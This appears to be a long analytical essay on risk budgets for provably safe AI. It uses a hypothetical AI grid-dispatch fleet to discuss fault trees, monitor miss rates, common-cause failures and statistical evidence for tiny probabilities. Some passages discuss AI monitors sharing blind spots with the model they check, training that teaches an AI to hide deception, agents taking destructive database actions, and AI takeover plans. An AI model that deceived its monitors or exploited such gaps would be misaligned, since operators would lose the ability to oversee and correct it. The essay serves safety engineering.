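They compared this with a limit on cumulative cost in three simulated tasks, aiming for 95 per cent of episodes to be safe. In one task, a lunar lander has to stay below a speed limit throughout its descent. In the other two, a simple robot or a car has to be steered to a goal. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, and the last column shows the results for the improved method.

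| Task | No safety limit | Limit on cumulative cost | Limit on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 15.7% | 11.0% | 4.7% |
| PointGoal1 (robot) | 19.4% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| CarGoal1 (car) | 20.1% | 10.6% | 0.9% |

The agent also performed better under the probability limit, earning an average reward of 14.6 on CarGoal1, compared with 7.9 under the cumulative limit and 17.7 with no limit. Results varied widely between runs, especially under the cumulative limit, and the agent still missed the target slightly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of discounting, because one limit applies to a sum of costs and the other to a probability.

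Mestres and colleagues had less success with this approach. When they put the probability constraint directly into training, learning tended to stall, possibly because the agent rarely received a safety signal. They went back to discounted costs. On a simulated humanoid learning to squat, their method violated the height limit less often than constrained policy optimization and performed the task better. An ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

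The signal would be far rarer for the grid fleet. If each simulated episode carried a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a million episodes would contain one catastrophe on average and would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. For limits that small, it makes more sense to train with whatever discount factor learns well and leave the guarantee to a verifier that doesn't discount. The exact backward calculation for a fixed period would give the AI that never repairs its transformer a blackout probability of 1, so the verifier would reject it. Reporting the training limit as the verified bound would be dangerous.

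### Discounting steps and discounting lives

The discount factor used in training is unrelated to whether deaths next century matter less than deaths today. Economists who give later benefits less weight use rates of a few per cent a year, and 3 per cent a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.9999997 per six-minute step. Someone who counts all lives equally, whenever people live, would use γ = 1. At γ = 0.99 with the same step, a death one year away has a weight below 10⁻³⁸², which no serious moral view supports.

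A specification writer who wants to treat later harm more leniently can do so openly by setting a separate harm threshold for each year. A discount factor copied from a training script hides that choice, and its effect depends on the length of the time step. If the grid's engineers changed from six-minute steps to one-second steps and kept γ at 0.99, the average length of the imaginary run would fall from ten hours to 100 seconds.

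## Dividing the total among components, failure modes and time

The grid fleet's limit of one catastrophe in a million years covers everything that could go wrong, from a bad dispatch command to a dropped data line. No single proof can cover all of that, because verifying the AI's policy and analyzing the communications network take teams with different expertise. Engineers usually apportion the limit, giving each part of the system a share, and each team shows that its part stays within its share. The limit also applies to the whole year, so the operators must divide it over time as well.

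### Shares for the grid fleet

Suppose a monitor checks every command before it reaches the grid, and a simpler backup controller takes over whenever verification fails. The engineers set aside a fifth of the yearly limit for causes nobody has thought of. They then divide the remaining 8 × 10⁻⁷ among four known routes to a catastrophe. The numbers of handovers, emergencies and outages are assumed.

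| Part | Yearly share | Route to a catastrophe | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's decisions | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | a dangerous command gets past the monitor | at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous commands a year, if the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 |
| Backup controller | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | the backup fails after a handover | at most 10⁻⁸ per handover, with 20 a year |
| Monitor | 10⁻⁷ | the monitor blocks a command that an emergency requires | at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ per emergency, with 5 a year |
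| Communications link | 10⁻⁷ | the link drops and a copy can't react | at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ per outage, with 50 a year |
| Reserve | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | unknown | nothing |

A dangerous command here means one that would cause a catastrophe if the grid carried it out. The AI's allowance for issuing dangerous commands, spread over 87.6 million actions, is 4.6 × 10⁻¹² per action. This is about 400 times higher than the 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ it would have to meet if there were no monitor and it were allotted the whole limit.

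The reserve is an unproven assumption that all the unlisted causes together produce less than one catastrophe in five million years, much as British aviation regulators assumed that an airliner has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Setting a reserve doesn't make unknown causes rarer. If engineers find a new cause, they should give it its own row and then ask whether the reserve was ever large enough.

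The other shares can be based on cost. If each tenfold reduction in a part's risk costs a fixed sum, the cheapest division gives each part a share in proportion to that sum. The table applies this rule to a case where a tenfold reduction costs £4 million for the AI's decisions, £2 million for the backup and £1 million each for the monitor and the link. Four equal shares would cost about £600,000 more in total, less than the price of a tenfold reduction for the monitor or the link. On these assumptions, finding a row missing from the table matters far more than fine-tuning the split.

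### Fault trees

A fault tree shows how the failures of different parts combine. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The catastrophe goes at the top. Beneath it the engineer writes the events that could cause it, then the causes of those events, and so on down to failures whose probability someone can estimate. For the grid fleet, a catastrophic blackout happens if any of these does:

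- the AI issues a dangerous command **and** the monitor misses it
- the operators hand over to the backup **and** the backup fails
- an emergency requires a command **and** the monitor blocks it
- the link drops **and** the grid needs a new command before it returns
- something happens that nobody listed

The five lines meet at an "OR gate", because any one of them is enough. The verifier adds their probabilities. By the union bound, the sum is never too low, however the events are related, though it may be slightly too high. If the other three known routes occurred only together with the AI's route, the true total for the four would be 4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the routes were independent, the sum would be right to within one part in a million.

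Each of the first four lines contains an "AND gate", meaning that both events have to happen. The probability of both is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first has happened. Multiplying the two average rates gives the same answer only if the events are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the only safe upper bound is the smaller of the two rates. For the AI's route, the combined rate could then be as high as 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, 400 times the limit for the whole fleet.

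So the claim that the monitor misses 1 dangerous command in 1,000 has to be about the dangerous commands this AI issues. A test on dangerous commands that engineers made up doesn't establish it.

### Failures that layers share

Take two safety layers that each fail once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Engineers call an event that disables several layers at once a common-cause failure. The simplest model of it assumes that a fixed share β of each layer's failures, which occur with probability *p*, strike both layers:

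$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 .$$

With β at 5 per cent, this gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the figure for independent failures.

| Layers | No shared failures | 5 per cent shared | 50 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A third layer adds little protection once some failures are shared. If 5 per cent of each layer's failures are shared, two layers can get back to a one-in-a-million chance of failing together only if each fails no more than once in 50,000 times. The model slightly understates the benefit of extra layers, since a real shared fault may disable two of three and leave one working.

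Redundancy is weakest when the layers are copies of one AI model. If a model makes random errors on 1 per cent of questions, asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.03 per cent. But if it always misreads a certain kind of storm forecast, all three answers will be wrong, and a monitor built from the same model will probably approve the resulting command. If such a monitor missed half of the AI's dangerous commands, the risk from the AI's route alone would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, 200 times the fleet's limit. Assuming that it misses half may not be pessimistic, since the agents that Mohammadi examined usually reacted alike to the same malicious instruction.

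A second layer is better if it works differently from the first. A protective relay, for example, trips when it measures too much current and uses no forecasts or learned weights. It can still fail because of worn parts or wrong settings, but rarely for the same reason as the AI.

Safeguards also fail without anyone noticing. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, separates evident failures, which operators see in normal work, from hidden ones, which appear only when somebody needs the broken part. The essay applies ideas from oil refining to AI and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence for now. A broken backup controller is a typical hidden failure. If the backup breaks once in ten years on average and operators test it monthly, it will be out of order about 1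 time in 240 when they need it. With daily tests the figure is about 1 in 7,300, still more than 10,000 times the table's allowance per handover. Operators can test the backup just before a planned handover, but an emergency leaves no time for a test, so they would need something more, such as a second backup already running.

The essay also warns that training an AI to pass tests for deception can teach it to deceive better, which turns evident failures into hidden ones. Something similar could happen on the grid without deception. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the dispatcher's dangerous errors, and developers then train away 90 per cent of those errors, all of which the monitor would have caught. The dispatcher now makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, but the monitor misses 1 in 100 of them. Although the risk hasn't changed, engineers who kept using the old miss rate would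 report a tenfold improvement.

### Shares over time

Equal shares are the obvious way to divide a limit over a fixed period. If there is no end date, the yearly shares must shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. Each rule in the table starts at the fleet's present limit.

| Share in year *n* | Year 10 | Year 30 | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ every year | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | no limit |
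| 10⁻⁶ divided by *n* | 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | no limit |
| 10⁻⁶ divided by *n*² | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| halves each year | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Halving the risk allowance each year is the textbook choice because the total is easy to calculate, but it becomes absurdly strict within a working lifetime. In year 30, each action could carry a risk of only 2 × 10⁻²³. Dividing the first year's allowance by *n*² in year *n* gives a slightly smaller total but leaves far more for later operators. Both rules assume that the system keeps getting safer, so a licence for a set number of years suits a power grid better.

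Within a fixed period, dividing the risk limit equally over time wastes most of it if the danger comes in bursts. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) illustrates this with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall during the race below 0.1 per cent. Going close to the wall saves a lot of time at the corners but none on the straights, so a good driver takes most of the permitted risk at the corners instead of keeping the same distance all the way round.

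Their method, iterative risk allocation, starts with equal shares and finds the best plan that respects them. It then moves risk from steps that used less than their share to steps whose share limited the plan, and plans again. Suppose a day on the grid has four six-hour periods with one unit of risk each. The three quiet periods use 0.1 units each, and the evening peak uses its whole unit and could use more. With the setting from one of their experiments, each quiet period's new share is 30 per cent of its old share plus 70 per cent of the risk it used, or 0.37 units. The evening peak receives the 1.89 units this frees, which brings its share to 2.89.

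No round of the method in Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation* makes the plan worse. They acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to reach the best division, although it did about as well as slower ones in simulations. It also needs a first plan that meets every individual share. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) avoids this requirement by giving spare risk to steps that exceed their shares.

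*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the clearest comparison with equal shares. The simulated vehicle had to cross a square in ten steps, around a randomly placed obstacle, with at most a 1 per cent chance of failure. The figures are averages over 100 runs, and the cost measures how hard the vehicle had to steer and accelerate.

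| Method | Chance of failure | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
| Shares by need | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 seconds |
| Planning from 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 seconds |

Planning from random samples exceeded the limit by a factor of 12 because it only approximates the limit. Shares by need used nearly all of the 1 per cent, so the union bound itself wasted very little. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) found the same pattern for a spacecraft docking with another under a 3 per cent limit. Equal shares used 1.23 per cent, while shares by need used 2.998 per cent and reduced the planner's cost function only slightly. An earlier test by Ono and Williams found a much larger gain for an underwater vehicle meant to stay close to the sea floor, whose average height above it fell from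 99.3 to 55.2. But they compared their method with a cruder one that also overstates the risk, so better sharing explains only part of the gain.

These results look different to people who bear the risk. In the vehicle test, dividing by need cut the cost by 8 per cent and made failure 44 times as likely. Both plans respected the limit, but the safer one left most of it unused, which also gave it a margin in case the model of the disturbances was wrong. A grid specification might reasonably give winter evenings a larger share and still cap the plan's total at, say, half the limit.

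With 1,000 copies, a market could also divide the risk by need. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) proposes a market for allocating risk and mentions power grid management as a use. Each copy chooses how much risk to buy at the current price, and the price moves until the total matches the limit. A copy facing a storm would buy more risk than a copy in a quiet valley, and no central planner would have to solve the whole problem.

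### Running accounts

Any division made in advance depends on guessing where the danger will be. A running account instead deducts each action's risk from what remains of the total, as in the probability account for dispatch commands. *Insuring Every Action* describes how to do this with money for software agents that alter databases or issue refunds. Before each action, a program estimates how much more the action could lose than a fixed safe alternative, such as asking a human for approval, and adds a margin for error. If the balance covers that amount, the program sets it aside and the action proceeds; otherwise, the program takes the safe alternative. If conditions change before the action runs, the program recalculates the amount. On the grid, a command assessed at noon would have to be reassessed before running a minute later if a line had tripped in between.

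Even with the margin, there is some chance that an action's loss exceeds the amount set aside for it. By the union bound, the chance that total losses ever exceed total reserves is at most the sum of these chances, so the program has to divide a small total probability among the actions, just as a specification divides a harm threshold. The experiments divided it equally. The paper reports its reserves at the 5 per cent level, so its guarantee could fail in one run in 20, which is 50,000 times the fleet's yearly limit.

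One experiment replayed 360 recorded runs of AI agents working on a database, with different budgets:

| Budget | Average loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |

With no controls, the agents lost between about $990 and $1,230, depending on the model. Deleting a table required a reserve of roughly 6,400, so once the budget exceeded that amount, the account allowed this worst action and most of the protection disappeared. An account for the grid therefore needs a second rule that no single command may use more than a small fraction of the year's allowance, even when the balance is full.

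Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, budget by component instead of by action. They set separate limits for an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, which add up to the total. They measure risk as expected harm, not as a probability. A monitor that sees only the system's inputs and outputs estimates each component's contribution and restricts or changes any component that exceeds its limit. For example, if the limits are 3, 2 and 5 and the components contribute 4, 1 and 2, the system's total of 7 is within the budget of 10, but its datasets still need correcting because they exceed their limit.

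Banerjee and Raju's rating procedure allocates any harm that comes from a combination of components, and they don't claim that the components are independent. But they treat the sum of the three as only approximately equal to the system's risk, whereas a provable specification would need a sum that is never lower than that risk. Their limits also apply to the current level of risk, not the total over time, so a component can stay just inside its limit for ten years without using up any allowance.

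*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap. Its "Cumulative Risk Exposure" measure adds up the predicted risk over a simulated car's next few steps, and a gatekeeper intervenes if the sum is too high. Despite the measure's name, the sum leaves out risks already taken.

### Resets, refunds and double counting

If the risk allowance resets every 1 January, the AI has a reason to use up the remainder on 31 December. With nine-tenths of the allowance left, the fleet could take on a risk of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ within two days, nearly twice the yearly limit, without breaking the rule for either year. A rolling allowance fixes this by counting each risk against the limit for 365 days after it is taken. It doesn't stop the AI from using up the allowance before the winter storms arrive, but reserving a share for winter would.

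Refunding the risk allowance after good luck is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. Suppose 1,000 commands each carry a risk of 10⁻⁹, which together use up the year's allowance. If the operators refund the allowance after every day without a blackout, the AI can issue another 1,000 such commands the next day. The full allowance will appear to be available every morning, while the yearly risk reaches 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. A refund isn't justified by a day without a blackout, because the risk was still taken. It is justified if an action removes future risk, for instance if engineers replace an overloaded transformer before it can fail.

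The rule is different for small harms that people recover from. Fleming and Cannon's *Time-Average Constraints in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* presents controllers that track past violations and adjust to keep the average over a fixed period within a limit. If the harm is voltage drifting slightly out of range, having few violations in the morning can justify allowing more in the afternoon.

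Double counting a safeguard causes the largest errors at AND gates. Suppose 4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous commands a year get past the monitor in trials. If the engineers then multiply that rate by the monitor's miss rate of 1 in 1,000, they will report a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but the true risk is still 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 400 times the fleet's limit.

The mistake can be harder to spot when the safeguards have different names. Suppose control-room staff catch nine out of ten of the dangerous commands they look at, so the engineers multiply the monitor's 1 in 1,000 by another 1 in 10. If the staff look at a command only when the monitor raises an alarm, they never see the ones it misses and add no protection against them. Engineers can find such errors by tracing the fault tree down to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the catastrophe. One cut set here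 contains only a dangerous command and a silent monitor, with no failure by the staff.

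## How far ahead harm can be predicted

Every share in a risk budget is calculated within a world model, so the share for next winter assumes that the model will still describe the grid then. Nobody can forecast in June how hard the wind will blow on a particular December evening, and wind affects both electricity supply and demand. The predictability horizon is the time beyond which a model's forecasts are little more informative than the long-run average. A harm bound can sometimes hold well beyond this horizon because it depends on the probability of a storm, not its date. It can also fail much sooner if the grid changes.

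### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, a small difference in the starting state grows exponentially. The Lyapunov time, *T*ᴸ, is how long the difference takes to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. Doubling takes about 0.69 of that time. If the error is δ₀ now and a forecast becomes useless when it reaches Δ, the predictability horizon is

$$t = T_L \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 °C, the error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4 °C. That takes six doublings, so the horizon is six days. Each tenfold improvement in thermometer accuracy adds only 3.3 days, extending the horizon to 9.3 days with thermometers ten times as accurate and to 12.6 days with thermometers a hundred times as accurate.

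Weather may be worse than this, because tiny errors in small eddies grow faster than large errors in storms. Suppose an error's last doubling takes a day and each earlier doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one after it. All the doublings together then take at most ten days, however small the initial error, so more accurate measurements can't extend the forecast horizon past ten days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

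### The two-week limit

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated it from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Later work has changed the limit only modestly. One 2019 study found that cutting current errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

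Vonich and Hakim argue that the true limit of weather prediction is longer. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast best matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were roughly the size of normal measurement error, and they reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a set of 61 forecasts fitted to a longer period of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

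The method needs data on the later weather, so nobody can use it to make a forecast. Some of the adjustments also corrected flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Their result may show that the atmosphere is more predictable than meteorologists thought, but a grid operator can use only the horizon that forecasters achieve in real time.

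AI forecasting models can also make a system look less chaotic than it is. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a standard toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but errors in its simulations grew about eight times too slowly. A network given the full data reproduced the true growth rate but forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately. The same trade-off appeared in the AI weather model Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps did so for 2.0 days, but its small errors grew more realistically.

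A verifier that used such a model could badly underestimate uncertainty. Suppose real errors double every day but the model's errors double every eight days. After eight days, a small disturbance would have doubled in the model but grown 256-fold in reality. The factor of eight comes from the toy system, and for larger starting errors, forecasts from AI and physics-based weather models diverge at similar rates. Still, a specification writer should test how fast errors grow in a learned world model as well as how accurately it forecasts.

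### Forecasts of economies and politics

Demand on the grid also depends on how many factories are running, which is harder to forecast than the weather. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, call a forecast useless when its errors vary as much as the quantity itself, since always predicting the average would do as well. By this test, even the average of many professional forecasts could predict GDP growth only up to two quarters ahead. The published version (2021) found forecasts of several major economic variables "barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead". Staff at the euro area's central banks publish projections for up to three years ahead, according to the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018).

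Political forecasts can stay accurate further ahead when the subject changes slowly. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, and it fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

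This is weak evidence that anyone can predict AI catastrophes 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right, and they acknowledge small samples and rushed answers. They also rescored the forecasts as if events that nearly happened had occurred. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, but a nuclear war would have erased it. There is little other evidence because, as Open Philanthropy points out, many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score.

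### Chaos and change

A forecast that is useless by Breitung and Knüppel's test can still support a harm bound. Suppose that 1 day in 50 brings a severe storm, and that the grid fleet has a 10⁻⁷ chance of causing a catastrophe on a stormy day and a 10⁻¹⁰ chance on any other day. A year has 7.3 stormy days on average, so the yearly risk is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁶. The calculation uses the long-run frequency of storms, which chaos doesn't change, so it works even though chaos makes storm dates unpredictable after a week or two.

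If the climate changed and storms became twice as common, the yearly risk would rise to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the fleet would exceed its limit, even with no change to the fleet itself. If storms instead became 2 per cent more common each year, the fleet would stay within its limit for about 14 years. A bound based on long-run averages can therefore last as long as those averages hold, and the predictability horizon only marks the point where the model should switch from forecasts to averages. Breitung and Knüppel's test also assumes that the average and spread of the quantity stay constant over time.

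Past records can't show when that assumption will fail, and an AI system may itself cause the failure. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the old record stops being good evidence. Similarly, after ten years without a serious blackout on the grid, hospitals might stop maintaining their emergency generators, and the next blackout would kill more people than the model predicts. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

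### When the model is wrong at some step

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of model error at any step. The grid fleet takes about six weeks to complete 10,000 steps. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed probability over that period is only 37 per cent. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

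| Chance of model error per step | One day (240 steps) | Six weeks (10,000 steps) | One year (87,600 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 79% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 97.6% | 37% | 0.02% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.8% | 90% | 42% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.98% | 99% | 92% |

To keep the loss from model error below one in a million over a year, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹¹. It is also unclear whether any amount of evidence could support a figure that small.

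A single event rarely proves a probabilistic model wrong, so "wrong" needs a careful definition. One exact definition compares the model's probabilities for the next state with the true ones and sets ε to the largest total probability that the model assigns to the wrong states. Suppose the toy grid's model gives a normal grid a 0.010 chance of becoming strained in each step, but the true chance is 0.011. Then ε is 0.001, and over a day the rule allows the true blackout probability to be up to 21 percentage points above the calculated one. The calculated probability is about 0.26 per cent and the true one about 0.29 per cent. The rule allows for a much larger gap because it treats every model error as a disaster.

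The rule also assumes that each step adds a new chance of error. But if the engineers may have entered the wrong capacity for a power line, the model is either right all year or wrong all year. If the chance of that mistake is 10 per cent, the guarantee is 90 per cent after one step and after 87,600. The engineers can reduce this risk only by checking the line, not by shortening the horizon. Shorter horizons with fresh verification do help against errors that build up as the model ages, such as demand that drifts away from last month's estimate.

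### Is the world too complex to model?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone could build a suitable world model. To be both sound and useful, the model has to cover everything that might really happen without covering so much that the bound becomes worthless. A commenter on the forum post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that both are possible "risible", and another comment asks how anyone could do this for human psychology. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that a proof about an AI's behaviour in the real world can fail because people may be wrong about how the world works.

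Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model cover the whole range of possible human behaviour. This keeps the guarantee valid but can make it too weak to use. Suppose 100 factories can each switch on their machines at any moment. A model that allows all 100 to do so at once doesn't need to predict what factory managers will do. If the grid has enough spare capacity for all of them, the proof succeeds. If it doesn't, the worst case is a certain blackout, so the bound on its probability is 1, which is useless even though 100 factories have never switched on together. The engineers could assume that at most 20 will switch on at once, but that is a claim about people and needs separate evidence.

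The argument that an AI can carry out a dangerous plan reliably only in a predictable world is somewhat persuasive for a deliberate takeover. It doesn't apply to accidents, because an AI can cause harm without foreseeing it. The software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX was not carrying out a plan, and an AI grid dispatcher that misreads a storm forecast could black out a region without having predicted anything correctly.

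Even deliberate plans need less prediction than the argument assumes. A sailor can reach a harbour without forecasting the waves, by correcting course whenever the boat drifts. An attacker can try a thousand passwords without knowing which will work. In both cases, the outcome can be predicted without predicting the path to it. A verifier may need to predict the path as well, because harm can occur anywhere along it.

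Steering can also make a system more predictable, as in the sailor's example. In the earlier frequency example, the control system removes a fifth of any deviation from 50 hertz in each step. If two copies of that grid start 0.1 hertz apart and meet the same disturbances, they are only about 0.01 hertz apart after ten steps. Because errors shrink instead of doubling, the grid's frequency can be predictable within a narrow range for years, even though the weather that disturbs it is not.

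### Staying where the model works

Dalrymple chose his programme's applications partly to avoid systems that are too chaotic to forecast. In his thesis for ARIA, he asks for areas that are "predictable in principle", meaning that sensitivity to initial conditions doesn't swamp the forecasts. Scientists should also broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it in enough detail. It should be hard to predict only because it has many moving parts or takes too long to compute.

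His list of candidates includes power dispatch, weather prediction and long-term research planning. Whether these meet his criterion depends on the time horizon. Weather prediction meets it for a few days ahead. Dispatching power for tomorrow meets it more easily than planning power lines for the next 30 years, which depends on economic forecasts that are barely informative after a year.

A specification can also confine the system to conditions that the model covers. If engineers have tested their grid model in winds of up to 100 kilometres an hour, the specification can require the fleet to hand over to the control room before stronger winds arrive. The operators then need to predict those winds only as far ahead as a safe handover takes. Forecasters usually predict such storms more than a day ahead, so the two-week limit doesn't matter here.

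To guard against failures that nobody forecasts, a monitor can compare incoming data with the model and stop the AI when they disagree. This covers a risk that a proof leaves open, because the proof guarantees only what happens in the model. The forum commenter thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says a real guarantee would make it pointless, which would be true only if the guarantee were about the world.

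With a monitor, the risk of catastrophe depends on how often the monitor misses a failure, as well as how often the model fails. Suppose the grid model fails once a year on average, the monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000, and 1 missed failure in 1,000 ends in a catastrophe. The yearly risk from missed failures is then 10⁻⁶, the fleet's entire limit, even though the model is almost certain to fail within a few years. Failures that the monitor catches add to the risk if the harm comes before the control room can take over. The control room has plenty of time if demand drifts away from the model over a week, but almost none in a voltage collapse.

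Some AI systems have no human operators who could take over and contain the harm. If an AI helps somebody release a pathogen, stopping the AI the next day doesn't stop the epidemic. The world model then has to cover the whole course of the harm, including how governments and the public respond, which is among the things people forecast worst.

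## Whether evidence can support a very small probability

Suppose the verifier has checked the grid fleet's specification and reports that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below one in a million. A regulator who has to approve the fleet needs to know what evidence shows that the probability is that low and not one in a thousand. The fleet's operating record won't provide that evidence soon, because a fleet with a yearly probability of one in a thousand would still have a 97 per cent chance of running for 30 years without a catastrophe.

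### What a clean record shows

Suppose the fleet has run for *n* years without a catastrophe, and that every year carries the same independent probability *p*. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that the record leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = -3.00 \;\Longrightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

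The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true probability were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no events would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 3 per cent.

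Showing that the grid fleet meets a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year would take about three million fleet-years without a catastrophe, or 4.7 million with one. Ten years without a catastrophe show only that the yearly probability is below about 26 per cent. These figures also assume that the fleet stays the same, but developers replace AI models every few months. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the logs of an old AI agent are often not enough on their own to determine the risk of a changed version.

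*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up the rule's upper bounds for several risks gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose engineers test each of five components 1,000 times and see no failures. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.003 for each component's failure rate, and these add up to 0.015. But if the five failure rates added up to more than 0.003, the engineers would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures in any of the tests, so the same tests support an upper bound of 0.003 on the total.

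Bayesian statistics gives a single probability instead of an upper limit. It starts from a prior, a set of weights on the possible failure rates, and updates the weights as data arrive. When the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 30 years without a catastrophe, a prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives a 3.1 per cent chance of one next year. Jeffreys' prior, another common way to represent ignorance, gives 1.6 per cent. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) therefore recommend building real information into the prior.

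A claim that a probability is very small has to rest almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that if observers start with no knowledge of a program's reliability, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t*. By their formula, the fleet would need to run for a million years without a catastrophe before the chance of one in the next year fell to one in a million. Observers who want a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in that figure before testing starts.

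A good track record for the verification method doesn't justify such a strong belief either. If the method has worked on all ten earlier projects and engineers know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of working on the next one.

### Testing software faster

In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

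Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Running tests faster than real time helps only if the program acts slowly in real life. A flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so testers can't run it much faster than the flight. A program that acts once a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test per action, needs only about 1.3 years of testing. The grid AI acts every six minutes, but at its limit of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ per action, testers would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ clean decisions. At a tenth of a second each, those would take 100,000 processors eight years, and a large AI model would probably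 need longer for each decision.

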